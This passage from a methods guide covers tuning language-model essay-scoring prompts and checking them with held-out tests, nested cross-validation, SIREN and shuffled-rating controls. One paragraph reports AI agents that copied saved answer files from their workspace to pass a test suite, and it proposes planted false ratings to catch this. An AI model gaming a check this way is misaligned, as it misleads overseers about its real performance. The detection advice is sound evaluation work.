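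Pu and colleagues also ran three existing optimisers, including GEPA. Across these and their own method, tuned prompts had higher exact agreement than the original rubric in 34 of 36 comparisons. This is good evidence that tuning improves a bad prompt, but it doesn't show whether tuning improves a reasonable one, which is what the teachers need to know.

### Stronger hand-written prompts

HPSS, a study by Wen and colleagues, helps to answer this question because it includes several hand-designed prompts. Its method searches 12,960 combinations of ready-made choices, such as the scoring scale, the number of rated examples and the order of the parts, and tests 71 of them on the selection set. It does not write new rules from errors. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which shows how closely the scorer's ranking of the texts matches the human ranking.

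The search started from a widely used prompt from MT-Bench, a chatbot test, and improved on it by 29.4% on average. The table compares the prompt it found with the original and with the best of four stronger hand-designed alternatives.

| Dataset | GPT-4o-mini: MT-Bench / best hand-designed / HPSS | Qwen2.5-14B: MT-Bench / best hand-designed / HPSS |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.43 / 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.45 / 0.53 / 0.56 |
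| Dialogue | 0.56 / 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.51 / 0.64 / 0.70 |
| Hotel descriptions | 0.35 / 0.40 / 0.43 | 0.32 / 0.34 / 0.37 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.34 / 0.37 / 0.41 | 0.24 / 0.38 / 0.40 |
| Stories | 0.46 / 0.56 / 0.55 | 0.41 / 0.50 / 0.52 |

The average gain is 0.11 to 0.12 over the MT-Bench prompt but only about 0.03 over the best hand-designed prompt. The second comparison somewhat disadvantages tuning because it picks the best of four hand-designed prompts by their test results, and those prompts combine 20 model answers per text, while the tuned prompt needs one.

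The other optimisers in the study gave similar results. Wen and colleagues ran four of them, for a total of 40 comparisons across the datasets and models. The tuned prompts beat the MT-Bench prompt in 37 comparisons but beat the best hand-designed prompt in only seven.

Some of HPSS's gain carried over to texts from other sources. Wen and colleagues tuned prompts on one dataset and used them to score the same quality in another, such as coherence in summaries and then in stories. The tuned prompts beat the MT-Bench prompt in all eight cases and a hand-designed prompt with rated examples in seven. The options HPSS chooses from are general, which may be why its choices transfer. HPSS still beat the hand-designed prompts when it had only about 100 rated texts per dataset.

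Sometimes the best way to improve a scorer is to give it the guideline the human raters used. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) tested two untuned prompts, a short rubric and the full guideline that the human annotators had followed, on 1,941 turns of customer-service conversations. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for worse than chance.

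On toxicity, the guideline raised alpha from −0.40 to 0.76 for Qwen 3.5 9B and from −0.54 to 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama had been using the scale partly backwards, and reversing its scores would have raised alpha to 0.39. An optimiser that started from the short rubric could therefore have produced a large gain just by correcting the direction of the scale. On bias and personalisation, the guideline helped some models and hurt others.

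The teachers' seed prompt already describes every score, so they should expect gains from tuning closer to those measured against the expert rubrics and hand-designed prompts. Most of those gains also came from tuning on several hundred ratings rather than 30.

### Ten test questions

The drug-discovery study's test set was too small to establish much. Five experts rated a chemistry assistant's answers to 30 questions on four criteria, including completeness and clarity. The researchers put rated examples from 20 of the questions into the scorer's prompt and tested it on the other ten. They measured alignment by giving each score 1 if it matched the human majority, 0.5 if it was one step away and 0 if it was two steps away. Alignment rose from 0.800 to 0.862.

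Ten questions with four criteria make 40 judgements, so the gain of 0.062 comes to about 2.5 points, equivalent to five judgements each moving one half-point step closer. In the most favourable case, five judgements improved and none got worse. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, all five would go the same way one time in 16. The evidence is weaker still because judgements about the same answer are related.

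The test questions may not have been entirely new either. The researchers wrote 20 questions and had a language model reword each one four times, then drew the 30 from the resulting 100. Their final prompt contains eight rated examples. If they split the 30 at random, about three of the ten test questions would have had another version in the prompt, usually with different molecules. Keeping all versions of a question on the same side of the split would avoid this.

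Tuning mostly failed to fix the scorer's main fault, which was judging completeness more strictly than the experts did. It did so on seven of the 30 questions before tuning and on five after, even though those 30 include the examples in its prompt. The new prompt may well be better than the old one, but the test cannot distinguish a useful improvement from no improvement.

### Gains from small batches of ratings

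Kleinkop and colleagues provide better evidence about tuning on few ratings. Their scorer marked each conversation turn before that turn's human rating could influence the prompt, so every turn tested the current prompt. Each retuning added only 20 to 152 ratings.

On the streams where the mix of scores changed partway through, tuned prompts had a lower median error over all 500 turns than the untuned prompt for all 12 combinations of method and model. The error was 8% to 33% lower with GPT-5.4-nano and 30% to 44% lower with Gemma 4, an open-weight model. These figures include the period just after the change, when some tuned prompts did worse than the untuned one.

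Each figure is based on three streams. Kleinkop and colleagues had picked the methods from 23 candidate set-ups by how well they did on other samples from the same benchmark, which probably inflates their results a little. A language model wrote the starting prompt from a description of the criteria, so the study doesn't show what tuning would add to the annotators' own guideline.

### Missing in-sample figures and unpublished failures

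*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), an early study of prompt optimisation, introduced OPRO, a method in which a language model proposes new prompts after seeing earlier ones and their scores. The tuned prompts often overfitted, with training accuracy 5 to 20 points higher than test accuracy, but most still beat human-written prompts on the test items.

The paper argues that overfitting does less harm when all candidates overfit by a similar amount, because the best prompt in training is then still the best on new items. Wang and colleagues' fourth question is an exception, since the prompt that scored best on the selection set did worse than its predecessor on the test set.

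OPRO's gains also depended on the model. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) tried the method with smaller models on grade-school arithmetic. LLaMa-2-70b solved 28% of the test problems with the tuned prompt, 39% with the stock phrase "Let's think step by step", and 49% with that phrase plus two worked examples.

Later studies of scorers seldom report scores on both the tuning set and new items. Harada and colleagues and Wang and colleagues chose prompts by their QWK on a selection set, but their results tables contain only test scores. Pu and colleagues report that validation accuracy on the essays stayed near 41% over 100 rounds, below the 46.7% on the test set after five rounds, which shows no sign of inflation. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* and Wahi's calibration rounds include scores on both tuning and wider sets, but not the seed prompt's scores on both, so the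 size of any overstatement is unknown.

Test scores alone are enough to show that a prompt improved, but not how much a team with only in-sample scores should discount them. The gap between in-sample and test gains can be large. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), one optimiser raised accuracy on mathematics problems by 6 points on the selection set, from 78% to 84%, but by only 0.4 points on 250 test problems. GEPA, with the same model and problems, gained 5.6 points on the test problems.

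Published studies probably overstate how well tuning usually works. Most of them introduce a method, and a method that fails on new items is harder to publish. Researchers also tend to know their own method best and may set up its rivals less carefully. In *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Kan and colleagues (2026) tuned scorers for AI-generated images. On images rated for naturalness, their method raised the accuracy of one Llama 4 model from 21% to 28%, while an existing optimiser lowered it to 8%. Teams that tune a scoring prompt for their own use have no such reason to report only successes, but few of them publish.

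## How to check that a tuned prompt works on new items

The teachers have a prompt that matched 24 of their 30 ratings, and they must decide whether to use it to score the rest of the year's essays. They can check that one prompt or the procedure that produced it. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) makes the same distinction for machine learning in general and counts all tuning and selection as part of the procedure. Checking the prompt is enough for people who only want to use it, but those who plan to tune again, or who have too few ratings to set any aside, need to check the procedure.

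| Check | What it estimates | Ratings it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen test set | The deployed prompt's agreement and its gain over the seed prompt | A set that tuning never uses |
| Nested cross-validation | The average agreement of prompts that the procedure produces | Only the tuning ratings |
| SIREN | The agreement of a weighted shortlist of prompts | A set that tuning never uses |
| Shuffled ratings | How much agreement a search can find in noise | Only the tuning ratings |
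| Repeated runs | How much the result depends on chance in the search | Only the tuning ratings, plus a test set to compare the prompts |

### A frozen test set

A frozen test set is a held-out set that the teachers fix before tuning and use once, when the prompt is final.

1. They draw the test essays at random from the pile and rate them without looking at any machine scores.
2. They write down which measure they will use and what result would make them adopt the tuned prompt.
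3. They keep these essays and ratings away from the optimiser and from anyone who edits the prompt.
4. When tuning is over, they run the seed prompt and the tuned prompt on every test essay, with the same version of the model, and report the result whatever it is.

Holding out ratings for testing leaves fewer for tuning. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) split 100, 200 or 300 examples evenly between finding errors and choosing among prompts, and used additional examples for the test set.

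The scorer must also have no access to the test ratings. Wahi describes AI agents that found saved answer files in their workspace and copied from them. The agents passed all 47 cases in a contract suite, but only 68.1% after Wahi removed the files and the agents' tools. In one case, the agents repeated a mistake in the answer key that no real analysis would produce, which revealed the copying. Wahi now deliberately includes such cases. The teachers could add an excellent essay with a false rating of 1 to their test set and exclude it when calculating agreement. A scorer that gave the essay a 1 would probably have had access to the test ratings.

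### Comparing two prompts on the same essays

Suppose the test set has 100 essays, of which the seed prompt matches 55 and the tuned prompt 65, as in the earlier example.

| | Seed prompt matches | Seed prompt doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned prompt matches | 50 | 15 |
| Tuned prompt doesn't match | 5 | 30 |

The gain is (15 − 5)/100, or 10 points, and its standard error is

√[(0.20 − 0.10²)/100] = 0.044

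The 95% interval therefore runs from 1.5 to 18.5 points. If the teachers ignored the pairing and treated the two results as coming from different essays, the interval would run from −3.5 to 23.5, and they couldn't rule out that tuning had no effect.

QWK has no such simple formula, but the bootstrap can produce an interval for the difference:

1. Draw 100 essays at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep each essay's human rating and both machine scores together.
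2. Compute QWK for each prompt on the drawn essays and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Drawing separate essays for each prompt would lose the pairing. If some students wrote several essays, the teachers should draw students instead of essays and include every essay by each student drawn.

The bootstrap works poorly on small sets. If only one of 30 essays has a 5, about 36% of the resamples will contain no 5, and QWK depends heavily on such essays. Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals are usually too narrow below 100 items, which applies here too.

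A confidence interval computed on the same items used to choose a prompt does not correct for the bias from that choice. Zhang and colleagues simulated a choice among 50 equally good prompts on 500 items. The winner's score was 4.3 points too high on average, and the usual 95% interval around it contained the true value only 49% of the time. The interval was, if anything, too wide, but it was centered on an inflated score.

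### Holdouts of 4 to 19 cases

Wahi's holdouts show that a small suite can leave too few cases for a useful test. Wahi first ran the starting prompt on every case, then split each suite of at least 20 cases so that the tuning and test sets had the same share of passes. Wahi held out 19 of the 100 cases in the largest suite and four to eight cases in each of the others. Suites with fewer than 20 cases had no holdout.

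Suppose tuning does serious damage, breaking one case in five and fixing none. The last column shows how often a holdout would contain none of the broken cases.

| Cases in the holdout | Value of one case (points) | Chance of missing the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 41% |
| 8 | 12.5 | 17% |
| 19 | 5 | 1% |

Gains are harder to establish. With five cases or fewer, no result can pass McNemar's test at the 5% level.

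Even 19 cases give little information about the size of a gain. If the old and new prompts differ in correctness on 20% of cases, the standard error of the gain is 10 percentage points, and a revision with no real effect would still raise the number of correct cases by two or more about one time in five. The close match between Wahi's training and held-out gains is therefore partly luck, though Wahi considers it unlikely to be a coincidence.

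Wahi's program also warns of overfitting whenever a revision raises the training pass rate but not the held-out pass rate. On a small holdout, this rule would give many false alarms. If a revision fixes 5% of cases and breaks none, a holdout of eight cases will show no change 66% of the time.

### Nested cross-validation on 60 essays

With 60 rated essays, a separate test set would either be too small or leave too few essays for tuning. Nested cross-validation uses every essay for both tuning and testing, but never for both in the same run. The teachers shuffle the essays, number them, and divide them into five groups of 12, called folds.

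1. They set aside essays 1 to 12. Of the other 48, the optimiser uses 24 to write prompts and 24 to choose among them. It starts from the seed prompt and runs to the end. The teachers then score essays 1 to 12 with the prompt it returns and with the seed prompt.
2. They put that prompt away, set aside essays 13 to 24, and start again from the seed prompt. Essays 1 to 12 are now among the 48 for tuning.
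3. They do the same for essays 25 to 36, 37 to 48, and 49 to 60.

The results might look like this:

| Essays set aside | Tuned prompt, 24 selection essays | Tuned prompt, 12 test essays | Seed prompt, 12 test essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 19 | 8 | 7 |
| 13–24 | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| 25–36 | 18 | 7 | 8 |
| 37–48 | 19 | 8 | 6 |
| 49–60 | 20 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 96 of 120 (80%) | 38 of 60 (63%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |

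The held-out gain is 8 points. If every essay is in exactly two of the selection sets, the seed prompt's average agreement on those sets is also 55%, so the gain measured during the search was 25 points, which is 17 too high. The teachers should pool all 60 scores and compute QWK once, because QWK on 12 essays is very unstable.

To get the prompt they will use, they run the optimiser a sixth time, on all 60 essays. The 63% estimates how well prompts made this way do on average, and it may be slightly too low because each of the five was tuned on only 48 essays. The sixth prompt could be better or worse than average, and they can't tell which from the first five runs.

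*Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026) describes an extreme version with only seven annotated papers. The researchers ran an optimiser seven times from the same seed prompt, each time tuning on six papers and testing the resulting prompt on the remaining one. The seed prompt's section for extraction rules was empty, so the optimiser had to find the rules itself. Any two runs share five of their six tuning papers, so the seven results are far from independent. If a team deployed the prompt with the best test result, its choice would mostly depend on which test paper was easiest.

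Nested cross-validation needs no extra ratings, but it multiplies the computing. The increase hardly matters for 60 short essays but could matter for AI agents. In Wahi's 100-case run, testing took about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing errors and drafting and reviewing the edit took about 15,000. The procedure also has to be automatic, because a teacher who edits prompts by hand will still remember essays 1 to 12 when starting on the second fold.

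The result is roughly as precise as one from a 60-essay test. If the tuned and seed prompts differ on 20% of essays, the 8-point gain has a standard error of about 6 points. That standard error is only approximate because the folds share tuning essays, and Eve and colleagues cite a proof that the usual kinds of formula give biased estimates of the variance.

Repeating the whole procedure with new random splits makes the result depend less on how the items happened to be divided. When Eve and colleagues did this with image and text classifiers, 20 splits gave results as precise as those from a single test set of up to about 11 times the size. Precision kept improving well beyond five splits, although a common approximation suggests little gain after that point when each split tests on 20% of the data. Precision still has a limit because every split draws on the same rated items.

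### Cross-validating only the final prompt

A common mistake is to tune the prompt on all 60 essays, then divide them into folds and average the prompt's agreement over the folds. The optimiser doesn't run again for each fold, so the average is just the agreement on the 60 essays used for tuning. A prompt that matched the human ratings on 48 of them gets a "cross-validated" agreement of 80%.

A less obvious mistake is to let the optimiser write 20 prompts from all 60 essays and repeat only the choice among them in each fold. This corrects for picking a prompt that scored well by luck, but a rule written for essay 17 is still in the prompt when essay 17 is a test item.

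Nested cross-validation sometimes makes little difference. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares it with ordinary cross-validation for classifiers that predict from a language model's internal state whether a statement is correct. For one model, the ordinary method gave a score of 0.910 and the nested method 0.905, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For another model, the scores were 0.761 and 0.788. However, the search covered only ten values of one setting, and an optimiser that writes free text has far more room to overfit.

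### Keeping an author's essays together

Suppose the 60 essays come from 20 students who wrote three each. If the teachers assign essays to folds at random, about 97% of test essays will have another essay by the same student among the 48 used for tuning. A rule that suits one student's habits would then seem to work on new essays. Putting all of a student's essays in the same fold prevents this.

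The right grouping depends on what the scorer will be used for. If it will score new students on the same assignments, the teachers should group essays by student. If it will score new assignments, all essays on one question should go in the same fold, so that each test uses a question that was not used in tuning. With only two or three questions, the results will vary widely across folds, which reflects real uncertainty about how the prompt will perform on a new question. The same grouping rule applies when setting aside a frozen test set.

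### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues propose SIREN (Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split Evaluation), a reporting method that avoids rerunning the optimiser. It starts after tuning and needs a second set of rated items.

1. Keep a shortlist of prompts from the search and change nothing in it afterwards.
2. Split the new items at random into two halves.
3. Score every prompt on the first half and turn the scores into weights. A prompt with score s gets a weight proportional to e^(s/τ), where τ, the temperature, is 1 by default.
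4. Compute the prompts' scores on the second half and take their weighted average.
5. Repeat with ten random splits and average the results.
6. For a confidence interval, give each item a random weight and recalculate its effect on the result, 2,000 times. The calculation includes the item's effect on the prompts' weights as well as on their scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. They tuned prompts for 11 models on 100 questions per subject, using random search or DSPy, at four budgets. The shortlists had ten or six prompts, and the second set had more than 1,000 questions. The table shows how far each reported score was above or below a reference value, averaged over 44 combinations of model and budget.

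| Subject and search | Winner's own score (points) | SIREN (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 |

The gap of 1.0 to 3.1 points may not all be a winner's curse that SIREN removes, because the reference value is SIREN's own weighted average, calculated over many more splits. At the default temperature, two prompts that score 0.40 and 0.30 get weights in a ratio of e^0.1, or about 1.1 to 1, so the reference is close to a plain average of the shortlist. A winner that really is better than the other prompts will also score above that average.

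For example, when DSPy tuned a prompt for the model Yi-1.5 on mathematics with the smallest budget, the default prompt and the winner both scored 19.6%, while the reference, a nearly random pick from the shortlist, scored 16.1%. Someone who tuned a prompt would deploy the winner, so tuning would leave their score unchanged. Comparing the default with the reference would wrongly suggest that tuning had done harm.

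Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing each method's estimate with its own target. For the winner's score, the target was the average quality of the prompts that would win on redrawn sets of questions. The winner's score was on average 0.22 points above this target, about an eighth of its 1.85-point distance from the reference. SIREN's mean error against its own target was −0.05 points.

The 0.22 probably understates the winner's curse. They redrew questions from the existing set and judged each winning prompt by its average on that same set, so their estimate misses any luck that comes from which questions are in the set. As a rough upper limit, if all ten prompts on a shortlist were equally good and differed in correctness on 20% of questions, luck would put the winner about 1.4 points above the average. That could explain all of the difference for DSPy, but not most of the 5.2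 points for random search on mathematics at the smallest budget, so much of that lead must be real.

Tests on separate law questions support the same conclusion. With one model, the prompt that the search returned beat the weighted shortlist by 0.35 points in one experiment and 0.80 in another. In the first experiment, nested cross-validation with 20 full runs of the search gave 32.4% for the returned prompts, close to SIREN's average of 32.7%.

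SIREN suits someone who wants a valid interval for a whole shortlist, because its gradual weights keep the interval reliable when prompts are nearly tied. The teachers will deploy only one prompt. They could lower the temperature, which at 0.01 makes the weight ratio in the example above 22,000 to 1. But if they have a second rated set, using that set as a frozen test is simpler.

Berman and colleagues compared ways of correcting the winning option's score in simulated experiments. Choosing the winner on one part of the data and estimating its score on another worked best when the options were nearly equal, and the uncorrected score worked best when they were far apart. Corrections also made the estimates more variable, which can hide a real advantage over the default. Berman and colleagues recommend choosing the winner using uncorrected scores from all the data. Nested cross-validation likewise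 uses every essay in the final run and takes its estimate from the folds.

### A control run on shuffled ratings

A search can raise agreement even with meaningless ratings. To measure by how much, the teachers can shuffle their 30 ratings among the essays and rerun the whole optimiser from the seed prompt. Any agreement above chance in that run must come from noise.

*Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* (2026) shows the typical difference between training on true scores and training on shuffled ones. In the study, a neural network predicted people's scores on a mental rotation test from brain scans. When the network was trained on the true scores, its error fell for both training and test subjects. When it was trained on shuffled scores, its error still fell for training subjects, but its predictions for test subjects were no better than chance.

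The shuffled-ratings control needs no new model runs when the teachers are choosing among 20 finished prompts. They already have 600 machine scores and can compare them with thousands of shuffled sets of ratings. If QWK behaves like a correlation, one prompt's QWK on 30 shuffled ratings has a standard error of about 0.19. If the prompts' scores also correlate at 0.8 with one another, the best of the 20 will reach a QWK of roughly 0.15 on average. To measure how closely the optimiser can fit a prompt to chance patterns in the ratings, the teachers would need to rerun it on shuffled ratings.

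Repeating the shuffle many times gives a significance test. For *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity* (2026), the researchers reran their entire nested cross-validation, including tuning, on 200 shuffled versions of the data. The p-value is

p = (e + 1)/(M + 1)

where M is the number of shuffles and e is the number that did at least as well as the real data. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/201, or 0.005. In *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), one of the tests repeated the choice of settings inside each of 1,000 shuffles, and each group of related items kept a common relabelling. Shuffling only after the choice would leave out the luck that the test is meant to measure.

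The control can mislead in two ways. Exact agreement can rise on shuffled ratings without overfitting, because shuffling keeps the same mix of ratings and a scorer can match more of them by giving the most common score more often. QWK largely avoids this problem. A good scorer's agreement also varies more by chance on shuffled ratings than on real ones, so the gain on shuffled ratings is only a rough guide to how large the overfitting could be, and subtracting it from the real gain would not give a reliable correction.

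The main limitation is that the test only checks whether the scores have any relation to the ratings, so the seed prompt would pass it too. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers of brain recordings: shuffling the labels does not compare two models or rule out every kind of leak. To test the gain from tuning, the teachers can decide at random, for each held-out essay, whether to swap the seed prompt's score with the tuned prompt's, then recompute the difference in QWK. If they repeat this 10,000 times and few repetitions produce a difference as large as the real one, the gain is unlikely to be chance.

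### Several runs of the optimiser

Most optimisers make random choices, so two runs on the same essays return different prompts. A number called a random seed, which is unrelated to the seed prompt, determines these choices. Running the optimiser with five random seeds and testing all five prompts shows how much the result depends on the random choices. The variation can be large, as it was in Lumer and colleagues' three runs.

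Repeating a prompt search with new random seeds doesn't show how the results would vary with different items. Zhang and colleagues drew five separate sets of 100 law questions and ran the search on each with two random seeds. The 95% interval for one comparison was −2.98 to 1.89 points. Doubling the number of seeds narrowed it only slightly, to between −2.59 and 1.85, because there were still only five question sets.

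The teachers should report the average and range of all the runs. If they report only the best of five runs with 20 prompts each, they are in effect picking the best of 100 prompts, and the multiplier for the winner's curse rises from 1.87 to about 2.5. They can still deploy the prompt with the best selection score, as long as the figure they report for it comes from essays they didn't use to choose it.

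### Repeated looks at a test set

Suppose the frozen test gives a disappointing result, so the teachers adjust the prompt, test it again, and stop after five versions, keeping the best. They have now used the test set to select a prompt. If the five versions are equally good and differ from one another on 20% of essays, the best result will be about 4 points too high on average with 100 test essays and 7 points with 30. Looking at which essays the prompt got wrong biases the result more, because the teachers can write rules for those essays into the next version. Wahi's program therefore reports only the overall pass rate on the holdout and never shows the test cases to the models that diagnose errors and write or review revisions.

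Recht and colleagues found little sign of such wear on ImageNet, but that test set has tens of thousands of photographs.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed Thresholdout, a method for reusing a holdout safely. The analyst can use the holdout only through this method. For each new prompt, it compares agreement on the training set with agreement on the holdout. If the two are close, it confirms the training figure and reveals nothing else. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers. (The paper's introduction has the training figure in this second case too, which is probably a slip.) The analyst learns so little about the holdout that it is hard to overfit to it.

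The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of questions that reveal overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this second limit as the method's main weakness. Both limits describe growth rates, so they guarantee little for 30 essays.

Agreement on 30 holdout essays has a standard error of about 9 points, so a sensible threshold for treating training and holdout agreement as close would be about 18 points. For the prompt with 80% training agreement and 65% true agreement, the holdout would show a gap above that threshold only about a third of the time, even without the added noise. In the other cases, Thresholdout would return the inflated 80%.

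Dwork and colleagues' second method, SparseValidate, answers any yes-or-no question about the holdout, so it also works for QWK. After k answers, there are at most 2^k possible combinations of answers, so the chance of an error on the next question can grow by at most a factor of 2^k. If each test of "does this prompt beat the seed prompt?" has a 1% chance of a false yes, the chance after three earlier answers is at most 8%. If the teachers instead read the exact number of matches out of 100, each look has 101 possible outcomes, and after three looks the limit is far above 100% and therefore useless.

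With sets this small, it is practical to test the prompt only once, or to decide in advance on a few pass-or-fail tests with a stricter standard. Afterwards, the teachers can move the test essays into the tuning set and rate new ones for the next test.

### Plans for 30, 100 and 300 ratings

Zhu and colleagues point out that a fixed number of human labels has to cover every stage. In their formula, the possible error from choosing among M candidate prompts with n selection labels grows with √(ln M/n), so cutting the list from 20 prompts to five reduces it as much as nearly doubling the number of selection labels.

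The margins below are for 95% intervals. They assume an agreement of about 60% and prompts that differ on 20% of essays.

| Ratings | Writing / selecting / testing | Candidates | Margin for agreement (points) | Margin for the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 / 12 / 6 in each of five folds | Up to 5 | 18 | 16 |
| 100 | 20 / 30 / 50 | 5 to 10 | 14 | 12 |
| 300 | 50 / 100 / 150 | 20 | 8 | 7 |

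With 30 ratings, the teachers should first improve the prompt without using the ratings, for example by adding their full rating guideline, and then test it against the original on all 30. If they still want to tune, they can run nested cross-validation with five folds of six and then tune the final prompt on all 30. They can reasonably adopt that prompt if the tuned prompts did better across the folds and they agree with every rule it adds, but they can't claim to have measured a gain unless it is very large.

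With 100 ratings, a frozen test of 50 essays will usually reveal a prompt that makes scoring much worse, but it can't confirm a gain of ordinary size. If the optimiser is automatic, nested cross-validation on all 100 essays reduces the margin of error on the gain from 12 points to 9, but it doesn't test the deployed prompt itself.

With 300 ratings, the teachers can let the optimiser try 20 candidate prompts. If all 20 are equally good, the winner's score on the 100 selection essays will be about 6 points too high, but its score on the 150 test essays won't be inflated. A test of that size will detect a true gain of 10 points about 80% of the time but will miss most gains of 5 points.

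### Figures to report

Readers can judge a tuned scoring prompt if its report contains:

- the number of ratings used for writing, selecting and testing, how the team drew the items, and how many authors and questions they cover
- the number of candidate prompts and optimiser runs, including abandoned ones
- the agreement of both the seed and the tuned prompt on both the selection set and the test set, which is enough to compute inflation and overstatement
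- the number of test items that only the seed prompt got right and the number that only the tuned prompt got right
- an interval for the gain, and the method behind it
- exact agreement, QWK and MAE, with the mix of human ratings in each set and the number of unreadable answers
- how often two human raters agree on the same items
- the model version, and how many scores change when the same prompt runs twice
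- how many times anyone looked at the test results before the prompt was final
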